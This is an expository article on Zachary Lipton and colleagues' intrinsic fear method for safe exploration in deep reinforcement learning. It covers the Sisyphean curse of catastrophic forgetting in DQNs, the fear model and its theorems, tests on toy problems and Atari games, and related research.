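# Zachary Lipton's work on intrinsic fear and exploration in deep reinforcement learning

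## Background: safe exploration and what deep Q-networks forget

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of these do damage. Between 2016 and 2018, Zachary Lipton and his co-authors, most of them at Microsoft Research, wrote two papers on how an agent built on a neural network should explore. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* deals with agents that repeat disasters they had already learned to avoid. *BBQ-Networks* deals with a system that books movie tickets by conversation, a task in which an agent acting at random almost never succeeds and so has little to learn from.

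Lipton worked at the University of California, San Diego, and at Microsoft Research at the time, and later moved to Carnegie Mellon University. His co-authors on the final version of the fear paper were Kamyar Azizzadenesheli, Abhishek Kumar, Lihong Li, Jianfeng Gao and Li Deng. Lipton and colleagues submitted the paper to the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main venues for neural network research, and kept revising the preprint until March 2018. They also submitted it to ICLR 2018 as *Avoiding Catastrophic States with Intrinsic Fear*. ML Anthology's indexes of ICLR 2017 and ICLR 2018 papers don't list it under either title, which could equally mean that it was rejected or withdrawn. The dialogue paper appeared at AAAI 2018, a large general conference on artificial intelligence. Lipton wrote it with Lihong Li, Gao, Deng, Xiujun Li and Faisal Ahmed.

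### How a deep Q-network learns

At each step, the agent observes a state s, picks an action a, receives a numerical reward r and arrives in a next state s′. In a video game, the state might be the picture on the screen, the action a movement of the joystick and the reward the points scored. One step, written (s, a, r, s′), is called a transition. An episode is a run of steps from a starting state to an ending, such as the loss of the last life. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state.

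A good policy earns as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its undiscounted value, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 100.

The Q-function gives, for each state and action, the expected total future reward of taking that action in that state and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that knew it would need nothing else, since it could look up the values of the available actions and take the highest. The agent does not know it and has to estimate it from transitions. Q-learning, the standard method, exploits a consistency condition: the value of an action must equal, on average, the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best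 action in the state that follows. After each transition the method therefore computes a target,

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over the next actions a′,

or simply y = r if the episode has ended, and moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards it. The target itself contains an estimate. An error about one state thus spreads to the states that lead to it.

When there are few states, Q can be a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. A game screen can show far too many different pictures for a table to be practical. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an estimated value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s, a))².

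A network learns badly when it trains on transitions in order, because successive transitions resemble one another. A DQN therefore stores past transitions in a replay buffer and draws a random batch from it for each update. The buffer usually has a fixed size, so once it is full, new transitions replace the oldest ones.

The agent also needs some way to explore. Under the usual rule, ε-greedy, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Practitioners commonly start with a large ε and lower it during training.

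### The problem of safe exploration

ε-greedy exploration does not distinguish harmless experiments from ruinous ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five practical research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that the designers of a learning system did not intend. Some of these problems arise because the designer wrote down the wrong objective, but safe exploration is a problem even when the objective is right, because the agent has to act before it knows enough. The paper gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The task is to keep exploratory actions from doing harm, especially irreversible harm, that outweighs what the agent learns from them.

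Exploring in an Atari game can at worst lower the score, but a robot helicopter can crash, and an agent can get stuck in a state it cannot leave. Amodei and colleagues point out that the common exploration rules do nothing to avoid such outcomes. ε-greedy explores by acting at random, and R-max treats every untried action as promising. They add that following one plan over many steps could do more damage than moving at random, because a bad plan carried through is worse than a single mistake. A little prior knowledge can often help an agent avoid these dangers, just as a person knows to learn about tigers from a book rather than from a live one.

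Engineers often use hand-written rules to prevent failures, such as one that overrides a helicopter's policy and makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. For an agent that runs a power grid, the list of possible failures may be too long to write out.

The intrinsic fear paper uses a 2015 survey by Javier García and Fernando Fernández to sort research on more general solutions into two families of methods. One family changes the objective. Matthias Heger proposed in 1994 that an agent should maximise the worst return it might get, not the average. Other researchers penalise policies whose returns vary widely. Alexander Hans and colleagues (2008) defined a fatality as any return below a threshold and had the agent minimise the probability of one, using a safety function to identify unsafe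 states and a backup policy to steer away from them. Their method applies only when Q is a table.

The other family of methods uses outside knowledge to restrict what the agent tries. Most of the approaches that Amodei and colleagues list belong here: expert demonstrations, practice in a simulator, free exploration only inside a region known to be safe, a trusted policy that can recover from the agent's mistakes, and human review of risky actions. Human review is difficult because a learning agent may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for anyone to judge.

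Lipton and colleagues object to both families. Methods that change the objective need little advance knowledge, but they alter the agent's goal in every state, including safe ones. Methods that rely on outside knowledge may require more of it than anyone has. Lipton and colleagues propose a second network that predicts approaching catastrophe and lowers the value of states near it. This still changes the objective, but mostly close to the danger, and it requires only that someone or something can recognise a catastrophe after it has happened.

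That requirement is modest, but a method that learns from catastrophes cannot prevent the helicopter's first crash. Lipton and colleagues set out to stop agents from forgetting what they have learned from catastrophes, which is a narrower problem than the one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

### The Sisyphean curse

The name comes from the Greek myth of Sisyphus, who must roll a stone up a hill forever because it always rolls back down. The stone stands for the agent's knowledge of a catastrophe state. An optimal policy should rarely or never enter such a state, and an observer can recognise it once the agent reaches it.

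Lipton and colleagues built a very small game, Adventure Seeker, to show the problem. A player stands on a hill that slopes upward to the right. The state is one number, the player's position s, between 0 and 1. Each episode starts at a random position between 0.25 and 0.75. Every turn, the player moves 0.01 to the left or right, and the game adds noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward for the turn equals the position, so it increases as the player climbs. If the position goes above 1 or below 0, the player falls off the hill and the episode ends.

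Only a narrow strip near the edge is dangerous. At position 0.98, a player has about a 16 percent chance of falling on that turn by moving right and about a 0.1 percent chance by moving left. A fall carries no extra penalty, but the player loses all future reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying around 0.9 indefinitely is worth about 90, while walking from there straight over the edge is worth about 10. The best policy is always to go right below a certain threshold and always to go left above it.

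A DQN finds a good policy of this kind quickly. Then the trouble starts, and it has three steps.

1. Early in training the agent falls often. The replay buffer fills with falls, the estimated value of moving right near the edge drops, and the agent learns to turn back in time.
2. The agent now acts on the safe policy, and so its new transitions contain no falls. They gradually replace the old ones in the buffer.
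3. The network goes on training, but only on transitions from the safe part of the hill. Nothing in those data holds down its estimates near the edge. They can drift upward until moving right looks best there too, and the agent walks off the hill again.

The new falls enter the buffer, the agent relearns the lesson, and the cycle can begin again.

A table of values avoids this weakness because it stores each estimate separately. Suppose a table divides the hill into a hundred strips. An update for the strip at 0.60 changes only the entry for 0.60, so the entry for moving right at 0.99 keeps the value it had after the last fall for as long as the agent stays away. A network computes all its estimates from the same weights, so an update that improves one estimate shifts others.

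Suppose, for example, that the estimate for moving right is a straight line, b + ws, with two adjustable weights b and w. If one gradient step on a transition at position 0.60 raises the estimate there by 0.10, it raises the estimate at 0.99, the edge of the cliff, by about 0.12. A neural network can fit curves, so it may confine the change better, but its training does not penalise wrong estimates in regions from which it receives no examples. This effect is usually called catastrophic forgetting, a network's loss of what it learned about inputs that no longer appear in its training data. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, long before DQNs. "Catastrophic" refers here to the extent of the loss, not to falls or crashes.

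Lipton and colleagues hold that a heavy penalty for falling does not solve the problem, and the update rule supports this. A reward affects training only through the target of the transition that contains it. Once the buffer has discarded every transition that ends in a fall, the penalty contributes nothing to the next update, whatever its size. A larger penalty might delay the relapse, because the estimates near the edge start lower and have further to rise, but it provides no new evidence to keep them low.

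Keeping every transition forever helps less than one might expect, because safe transitions come to vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If the agent falls 100 times in its first 10,000 steps, falls make up 1 percent of the buffer. If it then behaves safely until the buffer holds 10 million transitions, falls make up a thousandth of a percent, and a random batch of 32 contains one about once in 3,000 updates. Random exploration rarely adds more falls. With ε at 0.1, the agent moves in the wrong direction about one time in twenty, and an agent that turns back at 0.9 would need a long run of wrong moves and unlucky noise to reach the edge. A more direct remedy is to store the dangerous transitions separately and replay them deliberately. Makoto Murata and Seiichi Ozawa proposed a memory-based method against forgetting in 2005, and Lipton and colleagues tried a version of the idea alongside their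 own method.

The three steps explain how a relapse can happen but do not prove that it must, since an estimate without supporting data could drift down as easily as up. In Adventure Seeker, the reward pushes the estimate up. The reward rises with height everywhere the safe agent goes, and a network that extends this pattern to the edge will overvalue the edge. Lipton and colleagues report that the DQN eventually collapses to a policy of moving right regardless of its position. They expect rewards to follow the same pattern in practical tasks, and give the example of a robot barber whose reward rises with the closeness of the shave until the blade cuts the customer.

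A different group, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018), also found support for the diagnosis in more complicated games. In *Trial without Error*, they had a person watch an agent play Atari games for four hours and step in before it did harm. They then combined this oversight with a supervised learning system that could help block catastrophic actions. When the class of catastrophes was simple, the scheme prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent in the same study failed to avoid them, which Saunders and colleagues attribute to catastrophic forgetting. Their scheme keeps a safeguard outside the agent's value estimates, where further training of the Q-network cannot erase it.

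## Intrinsic fear: the algorithm and what is proved about it

Intrinsic fear also keeps the knowledge of past disasters outside the Q-network, but uses it to penalize the agent during training instead of blocking actions. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) first described the method and gave only an informal argument that the penalty does no harm. The October 2017 version turned that argument into a theorem. The final version, from March 2018, replaced it with a more general theorem and added a second theorem about errors in the penalty.

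### The algorithm

The penalty comes from a second network, the fear model (called the danger model in the 2016 version). For a state s, it outputs F(s), the estimated probability that the state leads to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius k_r. Lipton and colleagues gave it the same architecture as the DQN except for the output layer, but any classifier would work. The method also requires a catastrophe detector, which in a self-driving car could be an impact sensor.

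On every turn, the agent goes through four steps.

1. It picks an action by the ε-greedy rule and stores the transition in the replay buffer.
2. If the new state is a catastrophe, it looks back over the episode. The last k_r states before the catastrophe go into a danger buffer and all earlier ones into a safe buffer. An episode shorter than k_r steps goes into the danger buffer whole.
3. It draws a random batch from the replay buffer and updates the Q-network, using targets that include the fear penalty.
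4. It draws a second batch, half from the danger buffer with the label 1 and half from the safe buffer with the label 0, and updates the fear model.

With a fear radius of 5, for example, a fall on the 30th turn adds five danger states and 25 safe ones.

The paper's prose and pseudocode differ slightly. The pseudocode puts k_r + 1 states into the danger buffer instead of k_r, which hardly matters. In the prose, the agent stores safe states only after a catastrophe, whereas in the final version's pseudocode it stores them on turns without one, leaving out the most recent states because their outcome is still unknown. This difference could matter more. If an agent follows the prose and stops having catastrophes, it adds nothing to either buffer, so its fear model never trains on the states the agent visits under its new, safe policy and could raise false alarms there.

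Half of every batch used to train the fear model consists of danger states, however rare they have become in the agent's recent experience. The Q-network's batches, drawn from the replay buffer, are not balanced this way. Balancing inflates the fear model's output. If 1 percent of all stored states are danger states, and 10 percent of visits to one particular state end in catastrophe, balanced batches multiply the odds of danger by 99, so a fear model that fits them perfectly outputs about 0.92 for that state instead of 0.1. F is therefore better read as a danger score than as a probability.

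The target for the Q-network is

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where the fear factor λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the next state ends the episode, the target is r − λ. The printed formula leaves out the discount factor γ, although the paper's own summary of Q-learning includes it, so this is probably a slip. The weight also starts at zero and rises in a straight line to λ over the first k_λ steps, because a fear model that has seen few catastrophes produces scores that mean little. The pseudocode computes this rising weight but then prints the full λ in the line for ordinary transitions, probably another slip.

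In the game Adventure Seeker, a player climbs a hill that ends in a cliff. Lipton and colleagues set λ to 40 for this game. For example, if the reward is 0.94 and the Q-network's highest value for the next state is 50, a fear score of 0.6 for that state gives a target of 0.94 + 50 − 40 × 0.6 = 26.94. A fear score of 0.1 gives a target of 46.94. (A discount factor of 0.99 would lower both by 0.5.) The agent would prefer the more dangerous state only if the Q-network overvalued it by more than 20.

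The Q-network can still forget under this scheme, and its estimates near the edge can drift upward while the agent stays away. But if the agent goes back up the hill, it now reaches states with a high fear score several steps before the cliff. The penalty on these new transitions lowers the estimates again, ideally before the agent falls. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a parent scolding a child for running around with a knife, so that the child learns without having to stab anyone.

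The penalty applies on every turn the player spends near the edge. At λ = 40, a fear score of 0.1 subtracts 4 per turn, while the hill gives a reward of at most 1. The penalty therefore exceeds the largest possible reward at any position with a score above 0.025. Lipton and colleagues set λ to 0.5 in the Atari games, so the penalty there never exceeds half a point per turn.

### How much reward the penalty can cost

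An agent that learns from penalised rewards may settle on a policy that does worse on the original rewards. The October 2017 theorem rules this out in an ideal case. If the fear model is perfect and an optimal policy never enters a danger state, that policy is still optimal after the penalty is added. It never incurs the penalty, so its return does not change, and the penalty cannot raise the return of any other policy.

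The 2018 theorem allows the optimal policy to spend some time in danger states, since avoiding them entirely can be hard in a noisy environment. Let π* be an optimal policy for the original reward that spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, and let π_F be an optimal policy for the penalised reward. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average return of π_F under the original reward is at most λε below that of π*. Average return means reward per step. With discounting, it is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − γ, so that a reward of 1 at every step averages 1, and the time spent in danger is weighted in the same way.

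The proof takes three steps. Write J(π) for the average return of a policy π in the original reward and D(π) for the fraction of its time that it spends in danger. With an exact fear model, its penalised return is J(π) − λD(π). Then

J(π_F) ≥ J(π_F) − λD(π_F) ≥ J(π*) − λD(π*) ≥ J(π*) − λε.

The first inequality holds because the penalty can only lower the return, the second because π_F is optimal for the penalised reward, and the third because π* spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger. The 2017 theorem is the case ε = 0.

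Whether the bound is informative depends on λ. If the optimal policy spends 1 percent of its time in danger (ε = 0.01), the loss is at most 0.005 at λ = 0.5, which is half a percent of the highest possible average return. At λ = 40 it is at most 0.4. No policy can lose more than 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so at λ = 40 the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.025. At that λ, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.01 only if the optimal policy spends no more than one step in 4,000 in danger.

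The same inequalities have a consequence that the paper does not state: with an exact fear model, π_F spends no more time in danger than π* does. The middle inequality rearranges to

λ(D(π*) − D(π_F)) ≥ J(π*) − J(π_F).

The right-hand side cannot be negative because π* is optimal for the original reward. D(π_F) is therefore at most D(π*), and any loss of reward comes with a reduction in danger.

A second unstated consequence is a limit on the time π_F spends in danger. If some policy avoids danger entirely, its penalised return is at least 0, so the penalised return of π_F must be at least 0 too. Since J(π_F) is at most 1, π_F spends at most 1/λ of its time in danger. This limit is 2.5 percent at λ = 40, but at λ = 0.5 it is 200 percent, which places no restriction on π_F. A designer who wants a firm limit on danger needs a large fear factor, but the theorem then gives little assurance about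 lost reward.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Intrinsic fear is a kind of reward shaping, which means adding rewards or penalties to guide a learner. Shaping can easily go wrong. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because every lap earned it more reward.

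Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids such accidents. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of each transition. The bicycle then gains for approaching the goal and pays for retreating. For the proof, subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the consistency condition that defines the Q-function. What results is the consistency condition for the shaped reward, solved by Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The shift is the same for every action in a state, so the ranking of the actions does not change. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason.

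This guarantee needs no assumption about where the optimal policy goes. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward except rescaling can make the agent's best policy a bad one under the original reward, unless one makes further assumptions about the task. The intrinsic fear penalty depends only on the state that the agent enters, so it does not have the potential-based form. Lipton and colleagues therefore need a further assumption, the limit on ε.

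A designer could put fear into the safe form by setting Φ(s) = −λF(s). The agent would then receive a penalty for entering danger and a reward for leaving it. At λ = 40 and γ = 0.99, a step from a fear score of 0.1 to one of 0.6 would bring a penalty of 19.76, and the step back would bring a reward of 20.04. Over a whole episode, these penalties and rewards add up to an amount that depends only on the starting state. The guarantee also requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode, so even an agent that falls off the cliff would have its penalty reversed. The agent would therefore be exactly as cautious as it is under the original reward. Intrinsic fear can make it more cautious, which is useful if the reward understates the harm of a catastrophe and a drawback otherwise.

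In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Forbes and colleagues extended potential-based shaping to learned bonuses, which change during training and may depend on the agent's whole history. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that, in effect, their conversion subtracts all the accumulated bonuses at the last step of an episode. This fits badly with Adventure Seeker, where a successful agent stays on the hill indefinitely and never reaches a last step. The 2024 paper also describes PIES, a method that lowers the weight of the shaping reward to zero during training. Intrinsic fear instead raises the weight of its penalty. Lowering that weight to zero would remove the penalty late in training, when an agent that has long behaved safely is most likely to have forgotten the cliff.

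### Errors in the fear model

Both versions of the first theorem assume an exact fear model. The second theorem of 2018 covers an agent whose fear model has learned from N labelled states and makes mistakes. It compares this agent with one that has the exact fear model, and measures the loss in average penalised return. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most a constant times

λ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_plan) · (d + log(1/δ))/N + (γ − γ_plan)/(1 − γ_plan).

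Here d is the VC dimension of the class of classifiers from which training selects the fear model. It measures the complexity of the class as the largest number of states that its members can label in every possible way. The discount factor γ_plan is the one the agent uses to compute its policy. It may be smaller than the true γ, and a smaller value shortens the planning horizon.

If the two discount factors are equal, the second term is zero and the first reduces to λ(d + log(1/δ))/N. The loss is then inversely proportional to the amount of data, and it rises with the complexity of the classifier and with the fear factor. The fear factor matters because it multiplies every false alarm. Suppose the fear model wrongly gives every safe position in Adventure Seeker a score of 0.05. At λ = 40, each turn then brings a penalty of 2 and a reward of at most 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying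 on the hill forever is worth −100 or less, whereas a fall brings a single penalty of 40, so the penalised reward would favour jumping.

The proof bounds the fear model's average error by 3200(d + log(1/δ))/N, which has a large constant. For a modest class with d = 100 and for δ = 0.05, keeping λ times this bound below 0.1 takes about 1.6 million labelled states at λ = 0.5 and about 130 million at λ = 40. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales than for choosing a sample size. Even the scaling is optimistic, because an error that falls in proportion to 1/N generally requires some classifier in the class to get every label right. In Adventure Seeker, chance helps decide whether a player near the edge falls, so the same position can appear in both buffers and no classifier can match all the labels.

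The second term does not depend on N, so more data cannot reduce it. With γ = 0.99 and γ_plan = 0.98, the first term halves but the second adds 0.5. In general, the sum of the two terms is a weighted average of 1 and the loss at the full horizon. A shorter horizon therefore improves the bound only if that loss exceeds 1, in which case the bound is already uninformative. Shortening the horizon may still help in practice, for instance by reducing the computation needed for planning, but this theorem does not justify it.

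The proof also mistakenly adds λF to the reward, whereas the method subtracts it. One step of the proof requires nonnegative rewards, but after the subtraction they can be as low as −λ. In a task that never ends, adding λ to every reward repairs this step without changing the best policy, but it increases the width of the reward range from 1 to 1 + λ and multiplies the horizon term by 1 + λ. If the agent plans with the true discount factor, that term is zero with or without the correction.

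The theorem also assumes that the fear model trains on the same distribution of states that the agent later visits. In practice, each update of the fear model changes the policy, and the new policy visits different states. The paper's appendix accounts for this by adding to the bound a term proportional to λ and to the difference between the old and new distributions. The term shrinks as the policy settles. The policy changes quickly during a relapse into old mistakes, so the bound is weakest when an accurate fear model matters most.

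### Where the assumptions can fail

All these results concern optimal policies. A DQN in training does not follow an optimal policy, and Q-learning with a neural network may never reach one. The theorems do not bound the number of catastrophes during learning or prove that the agent stops relapsing.

The definition of an exact fear model is also less clear than the theorems require. If a danger state is any state from which a catastrophe can follow within a few steps, then every position in Adventure Seeker is one. The noise in the game has no upper limit, so a single step could carry the player over the edge even from the middle of the hill, although the noise would have to be about fifty times its usual size. Then ε = 1 and the first theorem gives no useful guarantee. A sensible definition has to use the probability of a catastrophe, but that depends on how the agent behaves afterwards.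 Position 0.95, for example, is much safer for a player who turns back than for one who walks on. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. Their fear model learns from experience under all the policies the agent followed during training, so its scores reflect a mixture of careful and reckless behaviour, but the theorems treat F as a fixed property of each state.

In some tasks, the best rewards are close to danger. The 2016 version gives the example of a pot of gold near the edge of a cliff. An optimal policy would fetch the gold, so ε may be large, and a strong penalty could teach the agent not to fetch it. Lipton and colleagues expect self-driving cars to be different, because a good driver should never be a split second away from hitting someone. The designer has to know before training which kind of task it is.

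Intrinsic fear also depends on detecting harm. An impact sensor registers a collision, but harm that appears late or leaves no signal produces no danger states, so the agent keeps treating the actions that caused it as safe. Detecting harm long after the event would help little, because the last k_r states before detection might be unrelated to the cause.

Danger must also be local in time, with warning signs early enough for the agent to turn back. A car cannot run someone over in the next second if nobody is nearby, so states with people close by are a natural danger zone. Lipton and colleagues concede in the 2016 and 2017 versions that the method might fail if a single action can, from any state, cause a catastrophe with high probability. The fear model scores states rather than actions, so in such a task it would have no safe region to steer the agent towards and would give no warning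 until the agent had chosen the fatal action.

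## Tests of intrinsic fear in toy problems and Atari games

Lipton and colleagues tested intrinsic fear in two toy problems and three Atari games. In each, they compared a plain DQN with one that had a fear model, looking at catastrophes and reward. They present most results as curves, so it is often hard to say how large an improvement was.

### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

In the toy problems, both the DQN and the fear model were small networks with one hidden layer of 128 units. For Adventure Seeker, the hill that ends in a cliff, Lipton and colleagues chose a fear radius of 5 because a player needs only a few moves to escape danger. They set the fear factor λ to 40 and phased the penalty in over the first 1,000 steps. Every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs, while the plain DQNs settled at a constant rate of falls per turn.

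The fear agents could almost completely stop falling because the dangerous strip is narrow. A player who turns back at position 0.95 falls on that turn only if the noise exceeds six standard deviations, which happens about once in a billion turns.

Cart-Pole is a standard test problem in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent earns 1 point per step until the pole falls or the cart runs off the screen. A perfect agent would never fail, but a plain DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes, and its failure rate levelled off above zero.

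Lipton and colleagues first tried a shorter fear radius here. Some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred catastrophes, while others did badly. In the bad runs, the fear model gave scores above 0.5 for exactly the last five steps before a catastrophe, when the agent could no longer save the pole. Each step in the standard simulator lasts 0.02 seconds, so the warning came 0.1 seconds ahead. In the good runs, the scores were often between 0.1 and 0.5. The researchers suspected that these intermediate scores helped the DQN by separating mild danger from imminent danger. They lengthened the radius to 20 so that some states would appear in both the danger and safe buffers and receive such scores.

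*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) makes a related point about dead ends, states from which death is unavoidable. The states just before a dead end may be the most important to flag, because a different action there can still help.

With a long radius, every state in the first Cart-Pole episodes counts as dangerous, because those episodes last fewer than 20 steps. Training diverged when the penalty applied at full strength from the start, so Lipton and colleagues phased it in over a million steps. The method worked well on Cart-Pole only after this tuning, which required them to watch agents fail. A designer who cannot tolerate many failures would have to choose the radius some other way.

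### Three Atari games

For the Atari games, Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, and counted each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, where the player shoots rocks and must avoid hitting them, the fear agent earned more reward and lost fewer lives than the plain DQN. In Seaquest, where a submarine shoots fish and must surface for oxygen, the fear agent earned more reward than the plain DQN but lost lives at a similar rate. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the fear agent learned to score, while the plain DQN scored nothing in the time allowed.

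Seaquest matters most for safety because it shows that an agent can respond to a danger penalty without becoming safer. The penalty is added to the same sum as the reward, so enough reward can outweigh it. If a hit counts as 1 point in training, five steps at the highest fear score subtract 2.5 points, and three extra hits more than make up for them. At λ = 0.5, the theory gives no upper bound on the time that the best policy under the penalised reward spends in danger. The fear agent in Seaquest scored more per life but did little to reduce deaths.

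Freeway reveals little about forgetting. The player scores only by getting a chicken across the road, and a chicken that moves at random seldom gets there. A DQN that has never scored has no good policy to forget, so poor exploration more likely explains its failure.

The experiment's definition of a catastrophe also poses a problem for Freeway. Lipton and colleagues describe all three games as having three lives, but the original Freeway, which Activision published for the Atari 2600, runs against a clock, and a car that hits the chicken only knocks it back. A detector that relied on a count of lives would never register a catastrophe, so the fear model would have no danger states to learn from. The Freeway result makes sense only if the experiment detected collisions some other way.

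### Other explanations for the improvement

Unlike the plain DQN, the fear agent also receives the full penalty λ when an episode ends in catastrophe. In Adventure Seeker, this penalty alone lowers the value of walking off the hill at position 0.9 from about 10 to about −26. Isolating the fear model's contribution would require testing a DQN with the final penalty but no fear model. Lipton and colleagues do not report such a test, although they hold that a penalty alone would not stop the relapses.

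Saunders and colleagues ran something close to this control in Pong. They penalized the agent for entering a zone near the bottom of the screen, with a penalty larger than the most it could earn in an episode. The agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time, but its rate of violations levelled off above zero. This supports the claim that a large penalty is not enough, although the agent used a different algorithm, A3C.

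Lipton and colleagues also tried oversampling, in which the DQN trains on stored catastrophes more often than it would under random sampling, but it did no better than the plain DQN. This result casts some doubt on their diagnosis, because an agent that relapses when catastrophes disappear from its training data should benefit from seeing them again. One possible explanation is that the stored transitions come too late. Just before the pole falls, every action fails, so the agent learns nothing about its earlier mistake from replaying that moment.

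Other researchers got mixed results with similar remedies. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018), an agent still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps, so the researchers began some episodes from the starting states of earlier episodes that had ended in crashes. The agent became more cautious, but its average reward did not improve.

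*Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022) reports a case in which oversampling worked. In an obstacle course with spikes, agents with an ordinary replay buffer learned the task and then lost the skill, as did agents with prioritised replay, which favours transitions with large prediction errors. An agent that stored its encounters with the spikes in a separate table and kept sampling from it continued to improve. Oversampling may therefore have failed in the intrinsic fear experiments because of how Lipton and colleagues implemented it or because of the tasks they chose.

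Off-policy learning is another possible cause. Q-learning estimates the value of acting optimally from data the agent gathered while acting differently, and with a neural network this can make the estimates unstable even without forgetting. The 2017 version of the paper therefore added expected SARSA, an algorithm whose target averages over the actions the current policy might take instead of assuming the best one. In the Pong experiment, violations persisted even though A3C learns on-policy and has no replay buffer.

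### Is forgetting the cause?

Saunders and colleagues tested the diagnosis more directly by switching off learning in an agent that had mastered Pong. While still learning, the agent tried to enter the forbidden zone 0.012 times per episode, or 0.079 times if it always took its most probable action. With the learning rate at zero, these figures fell to 0.003 and 0. During continued training, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3. Continued learning therefore causes the relapses. The test does not prove that missing data is the cause, because a learning rate of zero would also stop any other instability in training.

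In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) looked for interference, where learning about one part of a game damages what the network has learned about another. They trained an agent until its score stopped rising, then trained a copy that started every episode from the point the original had reached. Because the copy had its own weights, it could learn about the later part of the game without damaging the policy for the earlier part.

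In Montezuma's Revenge, the original agent stalled at 6,600 points, while copies reached up to 14,500. Across all the Atari games tested, copies of Rainbow, an improved DQN, raised the score by a median of 25 percent, and copies of a plain DQN by 17 percent. Training the original Rainbow agent for twice as long added only 3.3 percent, and doubling its network size added 7.4 percent, so neither explains the gain.

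This is strong evidence that learning about one part of a game can interfere with what a network has learned about another. However, Fedus and colleagues studied agents that stop improving, not agents that repeat old catastrophes. They also found little interference in Pong, where Saunders and colleagues saw relapses. The two findings are compatible because Fedus and colleagues divided Pong by score, and the agent meets similar situations at every score. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone, however, stops collecting data about it. On this reading, an agent forgets the places it no longer visits, as the Sisyphean curse predicts.

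Two other studies support parts of the mechanism. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that deep Q-learning agents with more interference also lost more of their best earlier performance. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on one car-parking task for 500,000 steps and then switched to another. An agent with a replay buffer kept the old skill as long as the buffer held enough examples of it. PPO, an on-policy method with no replay buffer, forgot the skill soon after the switch. The researchers changed the task in that study, whereas in Adventure Seeker the agent's own caution changes the data.

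*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measures forgetting by letting a network learn from its own predictions, which contain no new information, and checking how much its predictions change. In a DQN on Cart-Pole, this measure rose while the agent was learning fastest and fell as its knowledge settled. This timing differs from that of the Sisyphean curse, in which forgetting causes trouble later, once the agent has become safe. An overall measure could miss that later forgetting, because a few wrong estimates near the edge are enough for a relapse. In the paper's other experiments, networks learned most efficiently with a moderate amount of forgetting, so a designer may not want to eliminate it everywhere.

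In the 2016 version of the intrinsic fear paper, Lipton and colleagues held that the problem did not depend on the architecture of conventional networks. Later work suggests that the design of the learner matters a good deal. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025) made networks more resistant to forgetting by replacing the function that each unit applies to its input. With their function, an update for one input changes fewer of the network's responses to others. In *Understanding Forgetting in Artificial Neural Networks*, Ashley (2020) found that the amount of forgetting also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Lipton and colleagues trained their toy agents with only one optimiser, Adam.

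Deep networks can also lose the ability to learn entirely, as Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) observed in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* with agents that cycled through a series of Atari games. This loss does not fit the results on Adventure Seeker, where the DQN keeps recovering a good policy and losing it again. Forgetting remains the best explanation there, but the failure of oversampling leaves some doubt about how forgetting works. The results on network design also suggest that relapse is less inevitable than the word "curse" implies.

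### Later danger signals

Researchers have since built danger signals from other kinds of data. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) trained a reward function on pulse measurements that reflect people's fight-or-flight responses. In a simulated driving task, agents with this reward learned faster and with fewer collisions. People grow nervous before an accident, so the agent does not have to crash first to receive this signal.

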